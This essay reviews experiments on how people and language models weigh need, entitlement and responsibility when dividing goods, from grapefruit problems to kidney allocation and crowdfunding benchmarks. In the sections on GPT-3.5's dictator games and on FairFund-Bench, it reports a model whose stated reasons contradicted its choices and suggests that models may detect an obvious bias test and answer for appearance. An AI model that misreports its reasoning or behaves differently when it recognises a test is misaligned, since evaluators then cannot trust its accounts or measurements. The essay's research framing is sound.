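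When the numbers described vitamins, a large majority equalised them. When they described tastes, the most common choice was the utilitarian one, which hardly anybody had picked for vitamins. Every rule in the list above takes only the numbers as input, so it recommends the same division in both versions and can't match the most common answer to both. Professional economists and economics graduate students answered the vitamin problem in almost the same way as the applicants.

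However, the taste version also expresses liking as willingness to pay, which may have made people think of a market, where the highest bidder gets the goods. Some of the 35 percent might have answered differently if Jones had simply enjoyed grapefruit twice as much. Konow's question about the six pies mentioned no prices, and the majority chose an equal split.

### Making Smith worse off

Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested whether greater need brings a larger share by changing how much vitamin Smith gets from each fruit. The comparison between needs and tastes shows only that people treat the two differently. In one version, Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, so he needs more fruit to get the same amount of vitamin. Equalising now means leaving Jones with 4 grapefruit, which gives each man 400 milligrams. Again 82 percent of respondents equalised, even though Jones lost half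 of his grapefruit and nothing about him had changed.

They made the same change to the taste version by lowering the most that Smith would pay from 50 cents to 20. The share of respondents who equalised fell from 28 to 6 percent, and the share who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 percent. Averaging over all the answers shows the contrast more clearly:

| What Smith's number describes | Jones's average number of grapefruit when it is 50 | When it is 20 |
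|---|---|---|
| Vitamins absorbed | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Cents he would pay | 9.4 | 9.3 |

So the average respondent moved more than three grapefruit to Smith when his metabolism got worse, and almost none when his enthusiasm for fruit declined. (The lists of divisions to choose from weren't quite the same, so the averages are only rough.)

This generosity had a limit. In another version, Smith gets just 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, and equalising leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit and both men with about 200 milligrams. Compared with giving each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, Jones loses 400 milligrams and Smith gains only 36. Of 52 respondents, 38 percent still equalised, 27 percent preferred the six-each division, and 12 percent let Jones have all the grapefruit. People seem to accept a large sacrifice for someone in need as long as it does that person some good.

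Even when both men have needs, respondents' answers don't depend only on how much each man would benefit. In another problem, Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit, but his body can use it only together with half as much of a second vitamin, found in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The men therefore compete for avocados, and the possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original problem. Only 37 percent of 110 respondents made the benefits equal, while 38 percent chose six avocados each, which leaves Jones with 1,200 and Smith with 600. In the original problem, 2 percent chose that pair of outcomes. Perhaps an even split of the one fruit that both men need seemed fair in itself.

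The need in these problems is also fairly weak. Neither man is ill or short of vitamins, and more is always better, so neither ever has enough. In other cases, need can be hard to distinguish from taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste, or a matter of productivity. A test of need should use cases that most people would classify the same way, such as food for someone who is hungry.

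### When giving costs money

People can answer a question about fruit without giving up anything of their own, but in a dictator game they decide how much of their money to give away. In 1996, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman reported a dictator game in which the recipient was either an anonymous student or the American Red Cross. The dictators gave the student about a tenth of their money on average, and the Red Cross about three times as much. Need may not explain this difference, although the result is often taken as evidence that need matters. A well-known charity differs from a student in many other ways, including its reputation and the number of people it helps. Dictators may also enjoy giving to a charity without thinking much about what anybody lacks.

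Konow (2007), in *Mixed Feelings*, set out these motives in a formula. If a dictator keeps *X* and gives *x* to a recipient who already has *e*, the dictator's satisfaction is

*u(X) + f(x + e) + g(x)*

Here *u* is the value of the dictator's own money, *f* is concern for how much the recipient ends up with, and *g* is the pleasure of giving, which economists call "warm glow". Each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If warm glow is the dictator's only reason to give, *e* has no effect on the gift, because it appears only in *f*. If *f* matters, a recipient who already has more should get less. A test of whether *f* matters should therefore compare two recipients of the same kind who have different amounts, rather than a student and a charity.

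Gary Bolton and Elena Katok had run a similar experiment in which some dictators started with $18 and their recipients with $2, while others started with $15 and their recipients with $5. A dictator who cared only about the final amounts would give exactly $3 less in the second case, because the recipient already had $3 more. Konow reports that gifts fell by less than $3, so the dictators can't have cared only about the final amounts. But the result doesn't show whether they cared at all about how much the recipient had. Dictators with $15 also had less money of their own, and that alone could have led someone who gave only for the warm glow to give a little less. Konow's own experiment avoids this problem because the dictator always starts with $10, while the recipient starts with either nothing or $4. However, a student who starts an experiment with nothing isn't necessarily needy.

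Other laboratory experiments create need directly by setting a threshold that a participant's share has to reach. Some herding communities have a similar rule that lets households ask for animals when their own herd is too small to live on. A threshold makes need exact and easy to vary, but in one design, groups of three bargain over the money and can form coalitions. A member may therefore help another reach the threshold in return for support, or because the two got on well in an earlier task, which are reasons a spectator outside the group would not have.

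### Need against entitlement

Nobody had earned the fruit in the fruit problem, so it could not test need against entitlement. *Needs vs entitlements* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues 2011; journal version 2013) did so by pairing students from Norway and Germany with students from Uganda and Tanzania. Norway's income per person was 48 times Uganda's. Norwegian students had about $16,600 a year to spend, while students at the two African universities had rioted because their loans for books and meals had not been paid out.

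The 391 students spent 30 minutes typing out a text and earned either 5 or 10 cents per correct word, with the rate set by chance. Each student then saw how much each of several partners had produced, at what rate and in which country, and decided how to divide the pair's combined earnings. One of these divisions was actually paid out.

On average, the students gave away about the same share whatever country their partner came from, because the effects of need and entitlement roughly cancelled out. The European students had typed about three times as much as the African students, so when a European met an African, the African had contributed only 27 percent of the money on average. The Europeans gave their African partners more than those partners had earned, but gave other Europeans less than they had earned.

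Cappelen and colleagues separated the two with a model of the students' choices, similar to the one in the Norwegian investment experiment. According to its estimates, the share that Europeans gave to Africans would have been almost a third lower without any concern for need. They also used the model to predict how the European students would choose as impartial spectators, and found that they would still give a larger share to a more productive European than to a less productive African, despite the African student's greater need.

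The African students put more weight on need than the European students did, which was also in their interest. That is a good reason to get more direct evidence from real spectators. The prediction for spectators depends on the model being right. The model uses nationality as a measure of need, but some dictators may have compared their partner with other people in the partner's country. Nationality on its own had no detectable effect. Norwegians, for instance, treated Germans like other Norwegians. The Europeans' higher output probably also reflected more experience with computers, so a strict meritocrat might say they were lucky rather than deserving.

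The stakes were also small compared with the need. A few extra dollars would not lift a Ugandan student out of poverty, so the result is weak evidence of how people would divide money that someone needed for food.

### Needy recipients and millionaires

*Prompting Fairness* (Henry, 2024) was an early attempt to test a language model on need. It used the dictator game and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model played a human-resources executive and a rancher. Each character had $100 to divide in ten rounds with a recipient "in need" and in ten with a millionaire.

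The executive gave the needy recipient $50 every time, the same amount the model gave when it had no information about the recipient. The rancher gave more than $50 in two rounds, once $80 and once the full $100. When the recipient was a millionaire, the executive gave less than $50 in six rounds and the rancher in eight. In total, GPT-3.5 gave more than half in only 2 of 20 rounds with a needy recipient, but less than half in 14 of 20 with a millionaire. That looks more like reluctance to give to the rich than generosity towards the poor. If Henry had compared only the needy recipient with the millionaire, readers could have mistaken the whole difference for sensitivity to need.

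The model's explanations didn't match its choices either. As the executive, it always gave $50, yet it stated in every round that the recipient's need had affected its decision. When it gave millionaires less, it denied that their wealth had made any difference. A model's own account of whether need matters therefore can't replace a test that varies need and measures the allocation.

### Rare diseases and the meaning of "equality"

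Medicine offers more realistic cases, because treatments are often scarce and some patients are much sicker than others. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 208 vignettes about patients with rare genetic diseases. GPT-4.1 drafted the vignettes from medical databases, further prompts were used to criticise the drafts from the viewpoints of a clinician and a bioethicist, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed the resulting vignettes.

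Each vignette ends in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a 35-year-old woman with a disease that is making her legs stiff asks for an experimental gene therapy. It might improve her mobility, but nearly as many patients have got irreversibly worse as have improved. Granting her request counts as a choice for autonomy and refusing it as a choice for avoiding harm. Other vignettes involve beneficence (acting to improve the patient's health) or justice (the fair use of scarce resources). The models saw only the story and the two actions, and had to reply with a single letter.

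Zhao and colleagues counted how often each model chose a value when it was one of the two on offer. All 11 models chose justice at the highest rate, from 57 percent (Alibaba's Qwen3-14B) to 70 percent (DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B). They then divided justice into four kinds: need, equity (correcting for unequal access), equality and overall benefit. When the models chose justice, it was most often equality, and less often need or equity. The researchers conclude that the models have only a limited response to how severe a patient's condition is.

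The design doesn't support that conclusion very well. It defines equality by asking whether an expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model's refusal to fund the therapy could reflect equal treatment of patients, but it could also reflect a preference for saving money or for doing more good by spending it on other people. The design defines need in terms of other patients, who may be sicker and require the same resources. A choice for need can therefore go against the patient in the story, however sick that patient is.

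More importantly, no two vignettes differ only in severity. Choosing between an action labelled "justice" and one labelled "autonomy" shows which the model prefers across the stories, but not whether its choice depends on how severe the need is. To measure sensitivity to need, the experimenters would have to tell the same story twice, once about a patient who will die without the drug and once about a patient whom it would spare some discomfort. In a story about two patients competing for one drug, they could change which patient was sicker.

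The preference for justice may also come partly from a tendency to give the kind of answer expected of a committee when a committee is deciding. Of the three main GPT models' answers to vignettes involving justice, 324 concerned decisions by a committee, 27 by a medical team and 6 by an individual. Across the whole study, the chosen value was more strongly associated with the decision-maker than with the type of patient, the patient's age or the model. For example, when autonomy was an option, the odds that a GPT model chose it were 5.7 times as high for an individual's decision as for a committee's.

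Zhao and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, and collected only one answer from each model to each vignette. Their results are a reason to suspect that models give need too little weight, but don't measure how much weight models give it. Crowdfunding appeals, which the benchmark FairFund-Bench uses, are another source of realistic cases, but they often raise the question of who was at fault for the need.

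### What fair-division studies vary

A larger group of studies asks models to divide goods between people who value them differently. Two of the main standards in this research are envy-freeness and equitability. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, and equitable if everyone places the same value on their own bundle.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a bicycle, a heater and a radio. Ann values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Ben at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from an example by Hosseini and Khanna, who also allow goods to go to nobody:

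| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's points | Ben's points | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equitable, but Ann would rather have the bicycle |
| Bicycle | Heater | 45 | 40 | Envy-free, but nobody gets the radio |
| Bicycle | Heater and radio | 45 | 65 | Best for the worst-off person, but Ann envies Ben |
| Bicycle and radio | Heater | 80 | 40 | Largest total, but Ben envies Ann |

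Every way of giving out all three goods here leaves at least one person envying the other. Each person values the three goods at 100 points in total, so avoiding envy would require giving each a bundle they value at 50 or more, and no split does this.

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems of this kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each, and compared the answers with those from an earlier questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. People often chose the division that made everyone's points as equal as possible. The models rarely did, unless that division was also envy-free. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for people. When there was also money to divide, people often used it to even out the points, but GPT-4o was the only model that did. The gap between models and people narrowed when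 the models chose from a list, because GPT-4o and Claude then consistently favoured equitable divisions. Some of the original gap may therefore be due to the models' difficulty in finding equitable divisions rather than a preference against them.

Han and colleagues had each model play one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. The model decides whether its own bundle is acceptable or whether to swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, and the models matched people's answers between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Newer and larger models were not closer to people. GPT-5.6 Terra matched 61 percent, while Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, matched 67 percent. Most models accepted envy-free bundles more often than people did and accepted other bundles less often. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80 percent of the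 time, while people took it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people sometimes made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah's *Don't Try This at Home* compared models with algorithms instead of people. It used randomly generated problems and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did worse than an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's points. These models date from 2024, so their arithmetic mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. The setting, which is more relevant to need, made little difference to how the models divided things, whether siblings were sharing heirlooms after a parent's death, teams were sharing machines, or unnamed people were sharing unnamed objects. Han and colleagues similarly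 found few consistent effects when they replaced the pirates with refugees and the treasure with disaster-relief supplies.

This doesn't show that the models ignore need. Calling every claimant a refugee gives no reason to favour one over another. The studies vary how many points each claimant assigns to each good, which doesn't show whether the claimant needs the good or just likes it. In Cookson and colleagues' Spliddit data, every participant's points add up to 1,000, so someone who urgently needs a heater and someone who would quite like one could each give it 600 if neither cared much about the other goods. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the standards they test leave out need and merit.

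The same is true of the 40 points that Ben gives the heater. He might like how it looks, or he might have a sick child in an unheated flat. The table and its formal properties are the same either way, but if the child is the reason, many people would no longer be indifferent about who gets the heater. A model that ignored need could do just as well on these tests as one that gave it great weight. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to keep the 40 points and change the reason for them, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel did with the grapefruit.

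## Are people held responsible for their own misfortune?

The case of Ben and the heater gets harder if his flat is cold because he gambled away the money for the gas bill. He needs the heater just as much, but some people would be less willing to give it to him. They might hold him responsible for placing the bet, for losing it, or for everything that followed.

### Sharing after a gamble

Suppose Ann and Ben can each take $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Someone who can move money between them afterwards might leave the results alone because both had the same opportunities. Someone else might look only at what each ended up with and divide the total equally. A third person might even out luck between people who made the same choice, but keep differences that result from different choices.

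| What happened | Judging by opportunities | Judging by results | Judging by choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tossed, Ann won and Ben lost | Ann $100, Ben $0 | $50 each | $50 each |
| Ann took the $40, Ben tossed and lost | Ann $40, Ben $0 | $20 each | Ann $40, Ben $0 |
| Ann took the $40, Ben tossed and won | Ann $40, Ben $100 | $70 each | Ann $40, Ben $100 |

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) ran what they believed was the first experiment on fairness views about risk-taking. Many participants judged fairness only by the opportunities people had, but most favoured some redistribution after the outcomes were known. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to choices. This was true of impartial spectators as well as people with a stake, so self-interest can't fully explain these views.

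The coin toss is option luck in Dworkin's sense, so on his view nobody would owe Ben anything in any of the three cases. Most participants were more lenient. The experiment also shows that the meritocratic view, which treats choice and luck differently, is incomplete, because losing a gamble involves both.

### Blame that spreads beyond the choice

In *Just Luck*, the choice and the bad luck belonged to the same gamble. *Luck, choice and responsibility* (Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen, 2015) separated them. Spectators redistributed money between two people who each faced one kind of luck they could control and another they couldn't. Some spectators equalised everything or nothing, but many did something in between. Whether these spectators compensated a person for uncontrollable bad luck depended on how that person had handled the controllable kind, even though the two kinds were independent.

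For example, Ben could have insured his shop against theft but didn't. Nobody robs him, but a flood that no insurer would have covered destroys his stock. A spectator of this kind would help him less after the flood because he skipped the theft insurance. None of the three fairness views supports this. An egalitarian would help Ben regardless, a meritocrat would help him because he didn't choose the flood, and a libertarian wouldn't help him either way.

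People also hold others responsible for outcomes they had little real choice over. In *Choice and personal responsibility*, Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018) studied nominal choices, such as picking one of two identical lottery tickets, and forced choices, where the person has no acceptable alternative. They argue that neither kind meets the minimal conditions for a morally relevant choice. In their large-scale experiment, people still accepted inequality that resulted from such choices.

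The psychologist Bernard Weiner proposed in 1985 that people tend to feel anger when they think someone could have controlled a misfortune, and sympathy when they think it was uncontrollable. These feelings then affect how willing they are to help. A 2004 meta-analysis supports the theory, as Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) note in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a study of whether language models connect responsibility with help in the same way.

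### Two patients and one kidney

Hosseini and colleagues adapted their vignettes from Chan and others' 2024 study of people. Two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure.

The study tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026. Seven ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Each of the resulting 19 configurations went through every condition ten times, as if it were ten participants.

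In the first experiment, Patient A has already been chosen because of Patient B's behaviour. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how far B was responsible for the behaviour, for the kidney failure and for missing out on the transplant:

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | All models | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
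| Missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models' ratings of B's responsibility also changed about as much as people's did when B's conduct changed. In some versions B gave up the habit after the diagnosis, and in others B carried on. Giving it up lowered people's ratings of B's responsibility for the behaviour itself by only 0.08, but lowered their ratings of B's responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.79. The models' ratings fell by 0.11 and 0.89 respectively.

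The almost perfect match on behaviour depends partly on the format. Like the human participants, each model answered questions about many scenarios in one sitting. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the models' average rating for behaviour fell from about 4.4 to 4.0. There are no human ratings in that format to compare with.

### From responsibility to allocation

In the second experiment, the question was whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B, or one of them at random. This time, B had given up the habit in every scenario, and B's doctor expected B not to relapse, to recover as well as A, and to live as long. That removes the usual medical reasons for preferring A.

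Among people, 67.6 percent still chose A, 3.2 percent chose B, and about 29 percent preferred to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6 percent of trials. Reasoning models chose A in 9.4 percent of trials, and the other models did so in 24.7 percent. But Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, although it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials.

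The participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour. The models averaged 5.6 and people 3.9. The models judge B responsible but don't let that affect who gets the kidney, which Hosseini and colleagues call a "judgment-consequence gap".

However, the agreement about responsibility comes mostly from the first experiment. In the second, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for people. When asked whether it would be B's own fault if B missed out, the models averaged 2.9 and people 4.8. These lower ratings may partly explain why the models didn't act on B's responsibility.

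The versions in which B knew the risks give a better comparison, because the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1 in those versions, about the same as people's overall average. The models still chose A only 24 percent of the time. The gap is therefore real, though smaller than it appears in the figures for all versions combined.

### What the patient could have known

The second experiment also varied what B knew. In one version, both patients knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another they didn't know but could easily have found out, and the models treated this almost the same as knowing. In a third, they had no easy access to the information and most people around them didn't know either. This changed the models' answers a lot:

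| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Models, if B knew | Models, if B had no access | Largest difference among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on B's behaviour would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Missing the kidney is B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

The last column shows how far apart people's averages were across the three versions. Chan and colleagues found none of these differences significant.

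What B knew also affected who got the kidney. The models chose A in 24.2 percent of trials when B knew the risks and in 7.5 percent when B had no access to that information, while people's choices changed only slightly. People put a lot of weight on B's behaviour, much more than the models did.

The models therefore take at least some account of responsibility when they allocate. If people are less responsible for risks they could not have known about, the models tracked this part of responsibility better than people did. The human results fit the earlier finding that people hold others responsible even for nominal and forced choices.

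Hosseini and colleagues added versions in which a person or an AI had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe. The models treated these patients almost the same as patients who had no access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

### A principle or a reluctance to choose

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are committed to equal treatment as a principle. One of their reasons is that thinking widens the gap. Across the seven models that ran in both modes, thinking raised the rating of B's responsibility for missing the transplant by an average of 0.56 points out of 5, and random decisions rose from 81.5 to 88 percent. But two models account for most of the rise in random decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from choosing A in 32.8 percent of trials to 1.7 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five chose A at most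 5 percent of the time in either mode, so thinking could hardly have made them choose A less often.

The researchers also read what five of the models wrote about their decisions. In 279 trials, a model rated B as highly responsible and still decided at random. In 97 percent of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside for a reason such as equal treatment. This suggests the models didn't overlook the issue. It is weaker evidence of why they chose as they did, because a model can be wrong about its own choices, as GPT-3.5 was about its gifts to millionaires. The two OpenAI models in this check also gave explanations on request, because OpenAI doesn't make the underlying reasoning available.

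To check the wording, the researchers renamed the third option and ran five of the models again:

| Name of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The first three names all describe a fair lottery, and the models chose them about equally often. The drop for "decline to choose" is some evidence that the models' choices depend on whether the patients get equal chances. But a model that chose only on this basis would have little reason to decline, because declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the third option in every trial, whatever it was called. Their answers could come from a tendency to avoid choosing between two patients just as easily as from a preference for equal chances.

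Seeing the other scenarios and questions in the same conversation also encouraged the models to choose randomly. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent, and choices of A and of B both became more common. Random choice was still the most common answer.

Training models to avoid answers that look discriminatory could produce the same behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues think this training can't fully explain it, because the models rate choosing between people by their behaviour as unfair and the gap grows with thinking. This argument isn't very convincing, since training a model to favour equal treatment could also teach it to call unequal treatment unfair and to argue for that view at length.

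### Appeals for money

The kidney results suggest that models rarely penalise people for causing their own need. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that they regularly do when the question is how to divide money. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using a collection of about 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to what real appeals look like. Each of 15 stories came with five accounts of the cause. In one of the stories about rent, they were roughly as follows:

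| Account of the cause | What the person writes |
|---|---|
| None | Money has been tight lately |
| Structural | My employer laid me off after months of weak sales |
| Self-caused | I quit my job, hoping to find a better one |
| Stigmatised | My employer fired me for missing shifts because of my drinking |
| Stigmatised, with redemption | The same, but I am now more than 30 days sober |

Lukk added names that suggest a particular race and gender to the 75 texts, which produced 600 appeals, and gave these to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. They had to answer with numbers only, and Lukk turned off or limited their reasoning where possible.

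Five people told the same story with different causes, and an equal split would have given each of them $2,000. On average, the models gave $469 more to a person whose need was structural than to one whose need was self-caused. They gave the person with the self-caused need $691 more than the one whose need was stigmatised. The laid-off worker therefore got about $1,160 more than the worker who lost a job through drinking, a gap of more than half an equal share.

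Models gave an average of $795 more when redemption was added to a stigmatised cause, enough to bring the recovering drinker level with the person who quit. This average includes an outlier, Grok 4.20, which gave $3,508 more. The other models averaged about $590.

The direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size, which also depends on the instructions. The standard prompt asked models to divide the money by "funding priority". On a subset of the appeals, Lukk added a criterion to the prompt and mixed the stories within each group. The median model's gap between structural and self-caused need was $165 with the standard prompt, $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and $381 when it asked who was most deserving.

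Lukk concludes that models robustly reproduce human judgments of who deserves help. The human pattern comes from survey research by Wim van Oorschot and others on how Western publics judge people who claim welfare. One of the criteria they found is how much control claimants had over their need, along with how grateful they seem, what they have contributed, whether they belong to the same group as the judge, and how great the need is. But nobody has given these same appeals to people. The surveys support the direction of the models' choices, but they can't show whether people would take $469 from someone who quit a job, or $50, or $1,500. (Lukk does not treat the human pattern as a goal, and worries about models punishing people for stigmatised needs.)

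### Names and even splits

Lukk designed the benchmark mainly to explain why studies of racial and gender bias in models contradict each other. The same models can appear to favour or disfavour minorities depending on how the question is asked. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored people with Black, Hispanic and Asian names slightly higher than people with White names, by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points out of 5 respectively. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put people with Asian names slightly lower than people with White names, by 0.07 places. Hispanic names also ranked slightly lower, though that could be chance, and Black names ranked no differently. Gender made no detectable difference in the single ratings.

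The pattern was different again when models divided money. In "transparent" groups, where the appeals were identical except for the names, the median model always split the money equally, whether the names differed by race or by gender. The clearest exception was Grok 4.20, which split it equally in only about a third of the groups where race varied. When ranking people, some models even tried to treat them equally by giving several the same rank, which the instructions didn't allow.

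In "disguised" groups, each person also told a different story, which made the comparison of names less obvious. Lukk rotated the names among the stories so that differences between stories would cancel out. Equal splits fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender in the median model. The average gap between White and other names grew from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102.

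One explanation is that models recognise an obvious test for discrimination and give the answer that looks best, or they may just have learned how to respond to prompts of this type. An equal split is a sensible answer to identical appeals, but a model that followed that principle shouldn't favour any group in the disguised version either. Some of the $121 may be noise, however, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Random differences therefore don't cancel out, and they can be larger when the stories differ.

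The models treated the cause of need very differently from names. When five appeals differed only in the cause, and the models could see all the other details, the median model split the money equally only 3 percent of the time. So the models treat the cause as a reason to give someone more or less, rather than giving everyone the same amount whenever appeals look alike.

### Why the kidney and the money came out differently

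Different models cannot fully explain the conflict between the two studies, because some models were in both. With thinking turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided at random in every kidney trial but clearly favoured people who were less to blame for their need when it ranked appeals or divided money. More capable models also differed from lighter ones in opposite ways in the two studies. In the kidney trials where the researchers studied the models' reasoning, the more capable ones decided at random 98 percent of the time and the lighter ones 72 percent. With appeals for money, large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 responded most strongly to the cause of need, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded least.

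Another kidney study narrows down the possible explanations. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14 pairs of patients. The patients could differ in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependants, but in nine of the pairs they differed in only one of these. The models generally agreed with most people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed with them more about dependants.

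When a coin flip was an option, these models hardly ever chose it, while people chose it far more often. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin flip with statements, such as that both patients deserved the kidney or that they were too similar, but the models still rarely chose these. In a separate comparison of age, drinking and general health, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' age and health.

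| | Hosseini and colleagues | Dickerson and colleagues | Lukk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models allocate | One kidney | One kidney | $10,000, or places in a ranking |
| A way to treat everyone equally | Random choice | Coin flip, in one experiment | Equal split, for money only |
| A life is at stake | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Claimants have the same prospects | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
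| Questions about responsibility and fairness | Yes | No | No |
| Models favour the less responsible claimant | Rarely | Usually | Usually |

Neither the random option nor the fact that a life is at stake can explain the difference alone, because Dickerson and colleagues also offered a random option and also had models decide who got a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version about hip replacements, where the patients are in pain but not dying, and the models still mostly decided at random. They chose the non-smoker in 23.3 percent of hip trials, compared with 16 percent of kidney trials and 11.9 percent of trials with a lung cancer drug, but these differences weren't significant.

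The hip version is an imperfect test, though, because smoking doesn't cause the patients' joint disease and only makes the operation riskier. The models' ratings reflected this, putting the smoker's responsibility for the disease at 1.75 out of 5, which gave little reason to penalise the smoker. People might have been less forgiving if they hold others responsible for misfortune their choices didn't cause, as Mollerstrom and colleagues found, but there are no human answers to the hip version.

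A model dividing money can give someone a little less without leaving them with nothing, which is impossible with a kidney. This may make it easier to act on a mild preference. But the models also penalised self-caused need when they ranked appeals, where there is nothing to divide. Each of the three differences in cause made a difference of more than one place in a ranking of five. And in the study by Dickerson and colleagues, the models favoured the lighter drinker even though the other patient would get nothing.

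Explicit questions about fairness might have led the models to make more random decisions by reminding them that choosing by behaviour is controversial. But when the models saw the allocation question alone, random decisions only fell to 64 percent, so the fairness questions can't account for most of the effect.

That leaves the patients' prospects, which fit the results of all three studies. Hosseini and colleagues told the models that both patients would do equally well after the transplant. Dickerson and colleagues didn't, so their models could have preferred the lighter drinker because they expected the kidney to last longer. In the same way, someone who is still drinking may be unable to pay next month's rent either. The bonus for redemption points in this direction too, because getting sober improves a person's prospects without changing what caused the need. (It might also make the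 person seem less blameworthy.)

Differences in prospects are a less obvious explanation for the $469 difference between structural and self-caused need. In another of Lukk's rent stories, one person's car is wrecked in an accident and another's breaks down after its owner put off getting it checked. Neither person can afford to repair or replace the car, so the money should help them about equally. Some of the $469 may well be a response to responsibility itself.

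In the kidney study, two-thirds of people gave the kidney to Patient A even though the doctor expected the same outcome for both patients. Expected benefits can't explain their choices, at least if they believed the vignette. If the models' preferences in the other studies came mainly from expected benefits, the models would agree with people about who should get help, but for a different reason.

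Researchers could test this by removing the statement about equal prospects from the kidney vignette and leaving everything else the same. They could also add a similar statement to the money appeals, for instance that all applicants are equally likely to be able to pay their rent once they have caught up. The same models and a sample of people should answer every version. If the models then chose Patient A much more often and the dollar gaps mostly disappeared, the models were mainly responding to prospects. If neither result changed much, the difference between a kidney and money would be the more likely explanation.

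To test that, researchers could ask the models to split 100 lottery tickets for the kidney between the two patients. Giving Patient A 60 tickets would show a mild preference that the original three options could hide. Researchers could also require that a $10,000 grant all go to one of two applicants, with an option to choose at random. If the models then chose at random as often as they did with the kidney, it would suggest they are willing to give people less for causing their own need, but not to leave them with nothing.

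## How should a test of a language model be built?

The kidney study and the crowdfunding study are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. To find out which fact changes a model's answer, a researcher must use a single case, keep the sum and the claimants the same, and change one fact at a time.

### One case, eight versions

Suppose that Ann and Ben each spend an hour typing out letters for an experimenter. Ann gets $100 for the hour and Ben gets nothing. On the same day, Ben also loses $100 of his own. A spectator can now move any part of Ann's $100 to Ben. Three facts vary:

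- Entitlement: Ann got the $100 because she typed more letters, or because she won a lottery.
- Need: Ben has no money left for food this week, or he has $2,000 in savings.
- Responsibility: Ben lost his own $100 on a bet, or a thief took it.

Each of the three facts has two settings, which makes eight versions. Both people work and Ben loses $100 in every version. If he lost money only in the versions where he can't buy food, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model was responding to his need or to his loss.

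It is tempting to start from one version and change each fact once, which takes only four versions. But the effect of one fact can depend on another. Here are invented results for a model in the four lottery versions:

| How Ben lost his $100 | Ben's average share if he has savings | Ben's average share if he can't buy food | Sensitivity to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief took it | $40 | $60 | $20 |
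| He lost a bet | $30 | $35 | $5 |

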